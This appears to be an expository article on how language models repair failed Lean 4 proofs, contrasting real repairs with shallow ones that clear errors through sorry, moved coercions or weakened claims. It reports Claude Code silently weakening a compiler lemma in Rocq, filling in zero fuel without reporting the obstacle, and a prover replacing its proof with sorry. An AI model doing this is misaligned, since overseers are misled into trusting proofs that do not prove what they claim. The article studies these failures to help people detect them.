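# Proof repairs that clear the checker's error without advancing the proof

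## What a proof checker reports and what a repair changes

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and either accepts it or rejects it with error messages. Much of the current work on machine-written proofs uses Lean 4, which is both a proof checker and a programming language. Language models now write many Lean proofs, but most of their attempts on hard problems fail. Researchers commonly give the failed proof and its errors back to the model and ask for a corrected version. Many of these corrections improve the proof, but others remove the reported error and make the text look tidier without bringing the theorem any closer to being proved.

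No study seems to have counted how often a repair clears the error without advancing the proof. One reason may be that such repairs use the same ordinary edits as good ones, so nobody can pick them out by appearance. Telling them apart requires seeing how an edit affects what remains to prove, which takes some knowledge of how Lean works.

### From text to a checked term

Lean represents a theorem's statement as a type and its proof as a term, or expression, of that type. To check the proof, Lean checks that the term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a number and not a string. The full term for even a modest theorem is long and hard to read, and people rarely write one by hand. Instead, they write a script of tactics, which are commands such as "rewrite with this equation" or "try linear arithmetic".

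Tactics work on goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available at that point in the proof. According to *Tactic Proofs* in The Lean Language Reference, a tactic either fails or succeeds and leaves a list of new goals, possibly empty, and proving those is enough to prove the original goal. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Each goal corresponds to a gap in the underlying term, which the tactics fill in piece by piece.

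Lean's elaborator turns the script into a term. It runs the tactics and works out details that the script leaves implicit, such as which kind of number a "9" is. The term then goes to the kernel, a small type checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the elaborator does the inference and the kernel checks only that the result follows the rules of the type theory. A buggy tactic can't compromise soundness, because the kernel rejects any bad term it produces, so the kernel is the part one has to trust.

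Almost all the errors that a model sees come from the elaborator, before there is a finished term for the kernel to check. They show where the construction broke down, but they are a poor guide to how much of the theorem remains to be proved.

### An example proof, and the messages Lean can return

Take two real numbers x and y, with x at least 3 and y equal to x². Then y is at least 9. A model might write this in Lean as follows:

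```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  have h1 : 9 ≤ x^2 := by linarith
  rw [hy]
  exact h1
```

The two hypotheses are named `hx` and `hy`. The `have` line states an intermediate claim, `h1`, which the script proves immediately. The next line rewrites y as x² in the goal, which becomes 9 ≤ x², and the last line closes that goal with `h1`.

Lean rejects the proof at `linarith`. This tactic assumes the negation of the goal and looks for a contradiction by multiplying linear inequalities by constants and adding them up. It treats x² as a separate unknown z, unrelated to x. The facts are then x ≥ 3, y = z and z < 9. The values x = 3 and y = z = 0 satisfy all of them, so there is no contradiction. The only mistake is using `linarith` for this step. The claim is true, the plan is sound and the two later lines are correct.

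That is a failed tactic, and small changes to the script produce most of the other common messages. With `exact hx` as the last line, Lean reports a type mismatch, because `hx` proves 3 ≤ x and the goal is 9 ≤ x². With `exact h2`, it reports an unknown identifier. If the last line is missing, it reports unsolved goals. No tactic raises this last message, as Jovan Gerbscheid pointed out in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the public log of the Lean community's forum. It appears when every command has succeeded but Lean's final check finds a goal still open. A timeout means that Lean stopped after a set amount of computation. The goal may be false, or it may be true but need more computation than the limit allows.

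*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports 89,634 rejected tactics from one run of a proof search over 1,990 theorems. Type mismatches made up a fifth of them, failed rewrites 18% and unknown identifiers 8%, while unsolved goals and timeouts together made up less than 3%. The prover submits one tactic at a time, and a single tactic doesn't have to close a goal, so unsolved goals presumably make up a larger share of errors when a model writes the whole proof at once.

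### Why a placeholder is only a warning

In Lean, an author can write `sorry` to leave part of a proof for later. The Mathlib Manual, the handbook of Lean's main mathematics library, describes it as a temporary placeholder that closes the current goal, so that an incomplete proof still has a correct outline. Lean reports a warning for `sorry` but no error.

Lean's `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any statement. Kyle Miller notes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that users regard such a proof as unfinished only by convention. To the kernel, the term is complete and has the right type, although it rests on an axiom that nobody should use in a finished proof. Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem, which shows whether the theorem depends on `sorry`, either directly or through a lemma.

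A successful build can therefore mean very little. A log from the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), ends with the line "Build completed successfully". Just above it, Lean lists `sorryAx` among the axioms behind the main theorem. The people on that project know their work is unfinished, but a program that counts errors will not detect this unless it also checks for the placeholder.

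### The two obligations of an intermediate claim

Lean turns `have h : p := s; t` into the term `(fun (h : p) => t) s`, according to a passage from the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* that Tom (2022) quotes in a forum question, *have vs let*. The function takes any proof of the claim p and returns a proof of the goal, and s is the particular proof of p passed to it. An intermediate claim, such as the one the `have` line introduces in the example, therefore creates two obligations, to prove the claim and to prove the original goal from it.

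In a 2022 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Arthur Paulino posted code for a Lean `have` that comes without a proof. It returns exactly two goals: the claim, and the old goal with the claim added to its hypotheses. Mario Carneiro replied that `suffices` already did this with the goals in the other order.

In the example, the first obligation is 9 ≤ x², with `hx` and `hy` available as facts. The second is 9 ≤ y, with `h1` also available. The `rw` and `exact` lines prove the second, and the error concerns only the first.

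The two obligations share only the statement of the claim. According to The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language*, `have` is opaque, so the rest of the script can use the statement of `h1` but can't access its proof. A new proof of `h1` therefore can't break the place further down that relies on it (the use site) if the statement stays the same, but a new statement can. Weakening the claim makes the first obligation easier to meet but may make the second impossible.

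The right repair for the example leaves the statement alone. Call it edit A:

```lean
  have h1 : 9 ≤ x^2 := by nlinarith
```

The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith` with some multiplication: before it starts the linear search, it multiplies known inequalities together and adds the products to the list. The hypothesis `hx` amounts to x − 3 ≥ 0, and its product with itself is (x − 3)² ≥ 0. Multiplied out, that gives x² ≥ 6x − 9, and since x is at least 3, the right-hand side is at least 9. An identity puts the whole argument on one line:

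x² − 9 = (x − 3)² + 6(x − 3)

Both terms on the right are non-negative. Once the product is on the list, the remaining problem is linear and the search finds a contradiction. Both obligations then have proofs, and the kernel accepts the term.

The mistake that edit A corrects is common enough that researchers have introduced it deliberately. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) built a training set of about 260,000 broken proofs by damaging correct ones, partly by replacing `nlinarith` with a similar tactic such as `linarith`.

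### Repair rounds

A repair round is one cycle in which a model receives a failed proof with its errors and returns an edited proof. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a model of the same name receives the theorem's statement, some verified proofs of similar theorems, its own previous attempt and the raw text of Lean's messages about that attempt. The model writes a new version, Lean checks it, and the rounds continue until Lean verifies a proof or the budget runs out. Because the model sees only its most recent attempt, a difficulty that disappeared two rounds ago and has now come back will look like a new one.

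Repair rounds with checker feedback are useful on the whole. The larger OProver model proved 11.3% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university competition, with these rounds and 7.0% without them. Part of that gap probably comes from extra computation, since the version without feedback had the same number of first attempts but no retries. Still, many of the edits must have been good, and a definition of bad edits should not include them.

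An open obligation is a goal that the current text leaves unproved, whether or not Lean reports an error for it. An edit is a real repair if it leaves the open obligations closer to being proved, and proving them would still be enough to prove the theorem. A shallow repair removes the reported error but brings the proof no closer to completion.

Edit A is a real repair, and it is easy to classify because it leaves no open obligations. Replacing `linarith` with `sorry` is a shallow repair. It replaces the error with a warning, but 9 ≤ x² is still unproved. When two proofs are both unfinished, deciding which is closer to completion takes judgement or a measurement, such as how often fresh attempts finish the proof from each.

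Some shallow repairs do not even reduce the number of errors. Suppose the model deletes the `have` line and ends the script with `linarith` where `exact h1` used to be. The complaint about the old line is gone. But the goal after the rewrite is again 9 ≤ x², and `linarith` fails on it for the same reason as before, two lines further down in the original numbering. This is error relocation: a shallow repair after which the same difficulty causes a failure at another place or under another message. (A new error after an edit does not by itself prove relocation, since the fault may have been there all along, hidden behind the first one.)

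"Shallow" describes a repair's effect, whatever the size of the edit. Edit A adds one letter. OProver treated repairs that changed fewer than three tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text) as negligible and excluded them from its training examples, so it might well have excluded edit A. At the other extreme, a model can rewrite an entire proof without advancing it.

OProver's own case studies include an example. On problem A3 of the 1963 Putnam competition, the model first tried to derive a contradiction from the theorem's hypotheses. In doing so it applied `decide`, which works on propositions, to something that is not a proposition, and Lean reported a type mismatch. In the second round the model deleted the whole attempt and wrote `sorry`. The paper describes this as recovering a "viable proof scaffold", though it acknowledges that the theorem is not yet complete.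 Giving up the first attempt was sensible, since the hypotheses of a well-posed problem do not contradict one another and the attempt was probably hopeless. But the entire theorem still remains to be proved, so the repair is shallow by the definition above.

A looser standard can make such edits look like progress. For Deng and colleagues, a repair of a rejected tactic is a fix if it leads to a valid next proof state. In the run with 89,634 rejections, a single repair attempt produced 5,543 fixes, or 6.2%. The same run proved 83 theorems that the search had missed without repair, and lost 6 that it had found. The ratio of these figures is no estimate of shallow repairs. One counts tactics and the other theorems, and many fixes may have fallen on theorems that the search would have proved anyway. They do make plain how much can happen between a step that Lean accepts and a finished proof.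 (When these authors write of "shallow" failures, they mean local errors that a small edit can cure, which is a different sense of the word.)

### The same edits, real or shallow

*OProver* also summarizes the most common errors and what the model typically did about them in the next round.

| Error class | What the model usually did next |
|---|---|
| Unsolved goals, goal mismatch | Add a lemma that the argument lacked, or split into cases; restate the target so that it is easier to work with; bring the proof state into line with the next step |
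| Failed tactic or automation | Replace one-shot automation with explicit steps; reorder tactics; simplify the context first |
| Type or term mismatch | Rewrite ill-typed expressions; add explicit coercions or binders |
| Unknown identifier, namespace or notation | Give full names; open the right namespace; fix notation; substitute a lemma that is available |
| Incomplete induction or case split | Add missing branches; make sign or parity cases explicit; construct the required witnesses |
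| Timeout | Shorten the script; cut expensive search; use more structured local reasoning |

This list of observed habits includes no counts and no indication of how often each action led to a proof. The advice is reasonable, and a human Lean user would do much the same, but nearly every action in the right-hand column can also produce a shallow repair. A coercion, which converts a value from one type to another (a natural number to an integer, say), may supply what Lean needed, or it may change the claim so that it no longer fits where it is used. Similarly, a restated target may be equivalent to the old one, or it may only be easier to prove.

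The advice to introduce an intermediate lemma can also lead to either real progress or none. Another of OProver's case studies, on problem A1 of the 1986 Putnam competition, asks for a proof that 18 is the greatest value of x³ − 3x among the real numbers with x⁴ + 36 ≤ 13x². The first attempt failed with the same message as the example above, that `linarith` found no contradiction. In the second round the model added the claim that x² lies between 4 and 9, which follows because the condition factors as (x² − 4)(x² − 9) ≤ 0, and then treated positive and negative values of x separately. The new claim and the case split are enough to prove the upper bound. The printed proof still ends in `sorry` and doesn't show that the expression reaches 18, but less remains to be proved than before.

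Now suppose the model had instead added the upper bound itself as a lemma, with `sorry` for its proof. It would have followed the same advice in response to the same message, and the `linarith` error would also have gone away, but the hard part of the problem would have remained unproved in the lemma.

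## Adding coercions and type annotations

*OProver*'s summary lists adding an explicit coercion among the usual responses to a type mismatch. If such an edit changes what a claim means, Lean does not flag the change, because the new claim is as well formed as the old one.

Many type mismatches have nothing to do with conversion. For example, no coercion would fix the one that `exact hx` causes in the example proof. The harder cases involve two statements that look identical on paper but are about different kinds of numbers. *Simplifying Casts and Coercions* (Lewis and Madelaine, 2020) mentions the inequality n < 5 for a natural number n. Lean does not accept a proof of it as a proof of ↑n < 5, the same inequality in the integers, where the arrow marks the conversion of n. Type mismatches seem hard for models to repair. In the run by Deng and colleagues, one repair attempt fixed 1.8% of them,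 compared with 6.2% of all rejected tactics.

### How Lean places conversions

When Lean expects an integer and finds a natural number, it looks for a conversion and inserts it (The Lean Language Reference, *Coercions*). If it finds none, it reports the original type error (The Lean Language Reference, *Coercing Between Types*). So when a model gets a type mismatch error, Lean has usually already searched for a conversion at that spot and failed. Adding an explicit arrow there starts the same search and will probably fail too. An edit that clears the error has therefore often moved a conversion or changed the types in a claim, and either can change the mathematics.

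In a few places Lean does not search for a coercion, and there an annotation can be the right repair. The Reference's example is `n.bdiv 2` for a natural number `n`. Lean reports an invalid field because `bdiv` exists for integers but not for natural numbers. Writing `(n : Int).bdiv 2` solves the problem.

In an expression with several operations, the conversion can go in more than one place. If x and y are natural numbers and x + y should be an integer, the expression could mean ↑x + ↑y or ↑(x + y). A note in Lean's documentation, reproduced by the search engine LeanSearch, explains that Lean generally works from the outside in, so it treats the plus sign as integer addition and then converts x and y separately. For addition, both placements give the same value.

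For subtraction it does. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 5 in the naturals as 0. With a = 2 and b = 5, converting before subtracting gives ↑a − ↑b = −3, and converting afterwards gives ↑(a − b) = 0. Now add b back:

- ↑a − ↑b + ↑b = ↑a is true for all natural numbers a and b.
- ↑(a − b) + ↑b = ↑a is false here, since the left side is 5 and the right side is 2.

The Reference illustrates the same point with two functions whose definitions differ only in where the arrow goes. Given 4 and 8, one returns −4 and the other returns 0.

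An annotation can change the meaning of an operation elsewhere in the line. If `a` and `b` are natural numbers, the minus sign in `a - b + b = a` means truncated subtraction, and the claim is false when `a` is 2 and `b` is 5. If only the second `b` is annotated, as in `a - b + (b : ℤ) = a`, Lean converts all the variables to integers, because it chooses the conversions for a chain of arithmetic operators as a whole. (A copy of Lean's documentation hosted by utensil describes the mechanism.) The minus sign then means integer subtraction, and the claim is true.

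Naming the difference to tidy a proof can have the opposite effect. If a model defines a natural number k = a − b, the subtraction is truncated, and converting k later can't recover the lost −3. To convert after subtracting, an author can write `↑(a - b)` or `((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)`. The second form is a nested annotation, which *Coercion Insertion* in The Lean Language Reference recommends for precise control over the types. The shorter `(a - b : ℤ)` converts a and b before subtracting, although it looks as if it converts the result. In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, a user was puzzled that Lean had not used natural-number subtraction, and Chris Bailey explained that coercions go towards the leaves of the expression, giving (↑3) − (↑4) rather than ↑(3 − 4).

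Division behaves similarly. In the natural numbers 1/2 is 0, so converting the quotient to a rational number gives 0, while converting 1 and 2 before dividing gives one half. Converting to integers instead doesn't help, since integer division also discards the fraction.

### What Lean reports after the edit

Sometimes the type mismatch is the only fault, and fixing it is a real repair. Suppose the number x in the example proof came from a natural number n, with a hypothesis `hn : 3 ≤ n`, and the proof needs 3 ≤ ↑n in the real numbers. `exact hn` produces a type mismatch. `exact_mod_cast hn`, which adjusts the conversions before comparing the two statements, closes the goal, and Lean reports no further errors.

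Subtraction takes more care. The following theorem is about a natural number k, which is the truncated difference of a and b:

```lean
example (a b k : ℕ) (hab : b ≤ a) (hk : k = a - b) :
    (k : ℤ) + b = a := by
  have h : (a : ℤ) - b + b = a := by ring
  rw [hk]
  exact h
```

The tactic `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, proves `h`. After the rewrite, the goal is ↑(a − b) + ↑b = ↑a, but `h` has the arrows inside the subtraction, so Lean reports a type mismatch on the last line. These are the two statements from the bullet list above, so they differ mathematically as well as in notation.

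The library lemma that bridges the gap is `Nat.cast_sub`. As LeanSearch's *Cast of integers (additional theorems)* lists it, the lemma says that ↑(n − m) = ↑n − ↑m whenever m ≤ n. The condition is essential, because the two sides differ in every other case. If the model changes the `rw` line to

```lean
  rw [hk, Nat.cast_sub hab]
```

then the goal matches `h` and the proof is complete. If it writes `Nat.cast_sub` without `hab`, the type mismatch also disappears, but Lean adds b ≤ a to the list of goals. The script ends without proving it, so Lean reports unsolved goals and displays b ≤ a.

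This new error is a good sign because the edit has reduced the problem to a single inequality, which `hab` proves. If the theorem lacked `hab`, it would be false (take a = 2, b = 5 and k = 0), and the same error would be even more useful because it would show the missing assumption. An error count that weights a type mismatch and an unsolved goal equally would not show this progress.

*OProver* contains a case in which a model handled such a condition well. Problem A1 of the 1992 Putnam competition concerns a function on the integers, and in the second round the model converted an integer k to a natural number so that it could use induction. Lean doesn't make this conversion automatically, and the function `Int.toNat`, which does make it, sends every negative integer to 0. The model split the argument into the cases k ≥ 0 and k < 0. In the first case it passed the assumption k ≥ 0 to the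 lemma that justifies the conversion, and in the second it converted −k. Both conversions are sound, but the inductions that use them are still placeholders.

A worse way to remove the mismatch is to rewrite the intermediate claim so that it agrees with the goal:

```lean
  have h : ((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ) + b = a := by ring
```

The last line now passes, but the claim is no longer an identity, so `ring` fails on it. The error has moved from the end of the script to the `have` line, which makes this a case of error relocation. If `hab` is in the context, the new claim is true and a different tactic can prove it. Otherwise it is false, and further rounds spent on it are wasted. Lean's message does not distinguish the two cases very well, since `ring` fails in both.

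Lean may also report nothing. Suppose a proof needs b ≤ a, the model states it as 0 ≤ ↑a − ↑b, and the tactic fails. In the next round the model writes 0 ≤ ↑(a − b), which Lean accepts immediately because every natural number is at least 0. But the new claim is also true for a = 2 and b = 5, so it doesn't help prove b ≤ a. If a later step depends on b ≤ a, that step will fail, perhaps several lines away and with a message that doesn't mention conversions.

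The last two edits are constructed examples. None of *OProver*'s three case studies contains a conversion that changed a claim, and the paper doesn't report how often coercions led to a finished proof, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

### What the cast tactics can and cannot do

Lean has a family of tactics for conversions, also called casts. Lewis and Madelaine designed them for an earlier version of Lean, and the Lean 4 documentation (in the copy at verified-zkevm's *Lean.Elab.Tactic.NormCast*) still refers to their paper for a full description.

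The central tactic, `norm_cast`, moves arrows outward and removes them where it can. Lewis and Madelaine take the integer inequality ↑m + ↑n < 10 as an example. The tactic first rewrites 10 as the converted natural number ↑10. It then combines the left side into ↑(m + n) and drops the arrow on both sides, which leaves m + n < 10 in the natural numbers. Each step uses a proved lemma tagged for the purpose, so the tactic can't introduce a false equivalence.

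The lemma for sums has no condition, and LeanSearch lists its proof as the single word `rfl`, meaning that the two sides agree by computation. The lemma for differences requires m ≤ n, and the tactics vary in where they search for a proof of it.

| Tactic | What it does with conversions | Where b ≤ a has to come from |
|---|---|---|
| `norm_cast` | Moves arrows outward and removes them where possible | A hypothesis in the context |
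| `exact_mod_cast h` | Does the same to the goal and to `h`, then closes the goal with `h` | A hypothesis in the context |
| `push_cast` | Moves arrows inward, towards the variables | A fact that the author passes to it |
| `zify [hab]` | Turns a statement about natural numbers into one about integers | The fact in brackets |
| `omega` | Solves linear problems about natural numbers and integers together | A hypothesis, or a consequence of several |

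In the theorem about k, replacing the last line with `exact_mod_cast h` is another real repair, because `norm_cast` can find `hab`. If `hab` is missing, the type mismatch remains. When `exact_mod_cast` fails, the two statements probably differ by more than the placement of coercion arrows, so adding more arrows is unlikely to help.

leanprover-community's *Coercions*, a chapter of the Mathlib Manual, recommends passing facts to `zify` when natural-number subtraction is present. Its example turns a − b < c into ↑a − ↑b < ↑c with the help of b ≤ a. For division it has a similar tactic, `qify`, which moves a statement to the rational numbers, and the example there needs b to divide a and to be nonzero. The chapter also covers `lift`, which replaces an integer with a natural number. If the author gives no proof that the integer is non-negative, `lift` adds that as a new goal.

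`omega` needs the least help. Its supporting lemmas, some of which LeanSearch lists, convert facts such as 0 < a from the natural numbers to the integers. It splits each truncated subtraction a − b into two cases, one where b ≤ a and the difference is the usual one, and one where a < b and the difference is 0. It can therefore prove ↑(a − b) + ↑b = ↑a if the context contains linear facts that imply b ≤ a, such as b + 3 ≤ a. If the second case is possible, `omega` fails and prints constraints that a counterexample might satisfy. For the false claim in the previous subsection, these constraints are much more informative than `ring`'s failure. But `omega` doesn't work with real numbers or products of variables, so it can't replace the other tactics everywhere.

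### Checking a conversion on small numbers

A changed claim may produce a misleading error or none, so it makes sense to check the meaning of a conversion directly, starting with the claim as Lean has interpreted it, which may differ from what the model wrote. Lean displays inserted arrows in goals and in the output of `#print`. The setting `set_option pp.coercions false` replaces the arrows with the names of the conversion functions, as Yury Kudryashov mentions in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), so that ↑(a − b) appears as `Nat.cast (a - b)`. Some arrows remain, including the one that turns a substructure, such as a submonoid, into a type, but this rarely matters for numbers. The thing to look for is a minus or division sign inside the brackets of a conversion.

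The second step is to put in numbers. Lean can evaluate both versions of the claim:

```lean
#eval decide ((2 : ℤ) - 5 + 5 = 2)          -- true
#eval decide (((2 - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ) + 5 = 2)    -- false
```

The choice of numbers matters because with a = 5 and b = 2 both lines would return true, and the conversion would look harmless. Of the 36 pairs of numbers from 0 to 5, the 15 in which b is larger than a refute the second version. Tests of division should include a pair whose quotient isn't whole and a pair with a divisor of zero. Lean can't usefully evaluate equations between real numbers, so a claim about reals has to be tested on integers or rationals.

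The numbers must also satisfy the hypotheses available at that point in the proof. In the theorem about k, the pair 2 and 5 violates `hab`, so it doesn't count against the restated claim. If a pair does satisfy the hypotheses, one false result disproves the claim, though several true results don't prove it.

It is best to evaluate the old and new claims side by side. A test that only looks for false claims would pass the new claim 0 ≤ ↑(a − b), which is true for all natural numbers a and b. The old claim, 0 ≤ ↑a − ↑b, is false when a is 2 and b is 5. Such a disagreement shows that the edit changed more than notation, but it doesn't show which version the proof needs. In `a - b + (b : ℤ) = a`, for example, the annotation changed the claim for the better. Someone therefore has to compare the new claim with the place where the proof uses it.

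Such a check would be easy to add to a repair loop. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompts for a system that finds library lemmas and passes them to a model writing Lean proofs. The prompt for judging a proof plan lists "hidden coercion/casting jumps" first among steps that are often hard in Lean even when the mathematics is simple. The repair prompt instructs the model to respond to a type mismatch by comparing the expected and actual types, the arguments and the coercions. That is sensible advice for fixing the mismatch, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to evaluate the claim after changing it.

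The system also limits the harm by having the model write only the body of the proof, which the program inserts below a theorem statement that the model can't edit. A bad conversion can still spoil an intermediate claim and waste some rounds, but it can't alter the theorem. In a system where the model can edit the statement, moving one coercion arrow could turn it into a different theorem, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of that theorem.

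## Weakening or restating an intermediate claim

A misplaced coercion arrow changes a claim more or less by accident. A model can also change one openly, by writing a different statement after `have`. In the example proof, `linarith` can't prove 9 ≤ x², and one way to get rid of the error is to claim less. Call this edit B:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x^2 := by positivity
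  rw [hy]
  exact h1
```

The tactic `positivity` recognises expressions that can't be negative because of their form, such as squares, so the `have` line passes and the `linarith` error disappears. The rewrite turns the goal into 9 ≤ x², as before. But `h1` now proves only 0 ≤ x², and Lean reports a type mismatch on the last line. The script still lacks a proof of 9 ≤ x², so edit B is a case of error relocation. (The training reward in *OProver* would give it nothing, since it pays only for proofs that Lean verifies.)

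The new message is also less helpful than the old one. The `linarith` failure showed which inequality needed work, whereas a type mismatch can lead the model to look for a wrong argument or a missing coercion. Both statements are about real numbers, so no coercion will help.

### How much a claim can lose

When an edit replaces an intermediate claim C with a claim C′ that C implies, any proof of C also proves C′, so the claim gets no harder to prove. But any derivation of the goal G from C′ also works from C, so the goal gets no easier to derive. Edit B is an extreme case, because its claim is true of every real number. It therefore gives no information about x, and the whole theorem is left to prove on the last line.

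The statement 0 ≤ x² is weaker than 9 ≤ x² when `hx` is not assumed, because x = 1 satisfies only the first. Given `hx`, both are true, so a later round can still finish the proof. Replacing `exact h1` with `nlinarith` would finish it because `hx` is still in the context, but the proof would then not need `h1`.

A weaker claim can also be a perfectly good one. The inequality 3x ≤ x² holds whenever 9 ≤ x² does, and it also holds at x = −1, where 9 ≤ x² fails. Yet this version of the script is complete:

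```lean
  have h1 : 3 * x ≤ x^2 := by nlinarith
  rw [hy]
  linarith
```

The claim contains the only step that needs multiplication. The rest of the chain 9 ≤ 3x ≤ x² is linear, and `hx` supplies 9 ≤ 3x. A weaker claim is therefore enough if the facts and tactics available where it is used can prove what it leaves out.

| Statement of `h1` | Proving it | Proving the goal from it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ≤ x² | Takes a product of hypotheses | Immediate |
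| 3x ≤ x² | Takes a product of hypotheses | Linear arithmetic with `hx` |
| 0 ≤ x² | Immediate | As hard as the theorem |
| 9 ≤ y | As hard as the theorem | Immediate |
| 10 ≤ x² | Impossible, since it is false at x = 3 | Linear arithmetic |

The last two rows have the opposite fault. A model that receives the type mismatch from edit B could restate `h1` as 9 ≤ y and delete the rewrite. The last line would then pass, but the `have` line would have to prove the theorem itself. Alternating between two such edits can move the difficulty back and forth between these lines indefinitely. The strongest possible claim is `False`, which implies any goal. *OProver* used it in its hopeless first attempt at problem A3 of the 1963 Putnam competition.

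Some systems warn the model about both extremes. *ProofCompass* (2025) uses a general language model to guide a specialised prover. The language model chooses up to five lemmas as key steps, and its prompt rules out lemmas that restate the theorem's hypotheses or conclusion. That would exclude 9 ≤ y but not 0 ≤ x², which is useless but restates neither.

### A weakened statement in a compiler proof

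In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, while it wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proof was meant to show that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs.

Part of the work concerned programs that never stop. The standard method gives each run a budget of steps, called fuel. The proof must show that whenever the source program runs out of fuel, the compiled program also runs out with a budget at least as large. A program that never stops exhausts every budget, so this would show that its compiled version never stops either. The method fails for this compiler stage because compiled programs can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language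 and two after compilation.

The model removed the lower bound on the compiled program's fuel and filled in zero, without reporting the difficulty at that point. The weakened statement required only that the compiled program run out of some amount of fuel, and any program runs out of zero fuel.

The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem, where the missing bound was needed. If nothing later had relied on the statement, the checker would not have reported an error. Paraskevopoulou calls this the most concerning behaviour she observed and recommends that people review statements as carefully as proofs. The model eventually identified the obstacle and gave a counterexample, and the finished theorem covers only programs that terminate. This incident from one project shows that silent weakening happens, but not how often.

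### Restatements that are sound

Sometimes a claim is fine but its form doesn't suit the available tactics. The inequality 9 ≤ x² is equivalent to 0 ≤ (x − 3)(x + 3), and the second form is easier to prove because both factors are visibly non-negative. If the model replaced the first form with the second, `exact h1` would fail with the same kind of type mismatch as in edit B, even though the proof has advanced. One can tell the two cases apart by trying to derive the old claim from the new one. Multiplying out the product is enough to recover 9 ≤ x², whereas deriving it from 0 ≤ x² takes the whole original argument.

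A cautious model can avoid the mismatch altogether by putting the convenient form inside the proof of the old claim:

```lean
  have h1 : 9 ≤ x^2 := by
    have h0 : 0 ≤ (x - 3) * (x + 3) :=
      mul_nonneg (by linarith) (by linarith)
    nlinarith [h0]
```

The statement of `h1` hasn't changed, so nothing further down needs attention.

**Generalising for induction.** Induction often calls for a stronger claim than the one the proof needs. Suppose the claim is that the sum of the first n odd numbers is a perfect square. Knowing that the sum for n is some k² doesn't show that k² + 2n + 1 is a square, so the induction step fails. The step works for the stronger claim that the sum equals n², since n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A stronger claim requires proving more, but it also provides a stronger induction hypothesis. It must be true and imply the old claim, or at least the goal. A generalisation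 can easily be too strong to be true, so it is worth testing on a few small cases first.

The compiler proof needed a step of this kind. Its main theorem is that compiled code behaves correctly whatever program follows it, but the model's first version left out the part about what follows. For an expression with two parts, the proof must apply the induction hypothesis to the first part's code with the second part's code after it, which the first version didn't allow. According to Paraskevopoulou, the model corrected the statement after she pointed out the omission.

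**Correcting a false claim.** No tactic will prove a false claim, so the statement has to change. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai et al., 2026) describes a system built to find such claims. The system first writes a blueprint that breaks the theorem into lemmas and records their dependencies. A prover then works on each lemma separately, and if it finds a counterexample, it can prove the lemma's negation instead. The system uses the results to revise the blueprint and tries again.

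False lemmas were common. Over sixteen rounds of revision on PutnamBench, the prover refuted one to four lemmas on 292 of the 672 problems. A repair loop that treats every intermediate claim as true will presumably waste many rounds trying to prove false ones.

One refuted lemma came from problem A6 of the 1971 Putnam competition, which asks for a proof that if n^c is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a non-negative integer. The lemma claimed that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function satisfying f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function n^k. The function that is always 0 meets these conditions but is not a power function, since every power function n^k equals 1 at n = 1. The system therefore added the hypothesis f(1) = 1.

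Chung and colleagues call the result a strengthened statement. In the sense used here it is weaker, because the lemma now covers fewer functions and anyone applying it must first show that f(1) = 1. The function n^c meets this condition, since 1^c = 1. The corrected lemma is still very strong. Applied to n^c, it gives n^c = n^k for some natural number k, which settles the original problem almost immediately. The correction therefore removed an obligation that could not be met, but most of the problem's difficulty still lies in proving the lemma.

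In another case, from problem A6 of the 1989 competition, the lemma was that doubling a number appends a zero to its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists the lowest digit first, so the zero belongs at the front, and the prover refuted the lemma with n = 5. The next revision corrected the lemma and a related one about multiplying by four, and replaced a chain of later lemmas that had relied on the wrong order. When other results depend on a false claim, correcting only that claim will cause failures elsewhere.

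### Is the claim wrong, or only its proof?

In the example, the claim was true and only the tactic was wrong, but a model often has to guess which of the two to change. *Goedel-Architect* requires an explicit diagnosis when the prover fails to prove a lemma. The system changes the statement if it is wrong, but keeps the lemma and breaks it into smaller ones if the proof is merely too hard.

A counterexample checked by Lean proves that a lemma is false. But the prover may also declare a lemma false without disproving it, and if it is mistaken, the system could weaken a claim that was true and necessary. As a safeguard, the system reuses an old proof only while the lemma's statement and the lemmas it depends on remain unchanged. If a revision weakens a claim, results that relied on it can become unproved again. The number of solved problems rose from 200 to 508 over the sixteen rounds, but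 that increase reflects the splitting of hard lemmas and further proof attempts as well as corrections.

*MechMath* (2026) turns each unproved part of a proof into a separate subgoal and looks for obvious counterexamples and missing hypotheses. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) includes a prompt for replanning a proof around a stuck `have` statement. The model may correct the statement or break it up, but it must not change the wording or order of the proved statements. If it repeats the stuck statement, it must put something new between that statement and the last proved one. These rules protect finished work but don't by themselves ensure that the new statements are strong enough.

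*Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Adapt, a system for Rocq in which a language model chooses a repair strategy after each failure. The model can propose new lemmas or adapt existing ones, search the project for more material, or write the proof again. In one example, the project contains a lemma that n ≤ m implies n + 1 ≤ m + 1, but the proof needs the converse. Adapting the lemma means reversing it, and the system then has to prove the reversed statement because the old proof doesn't establish it.

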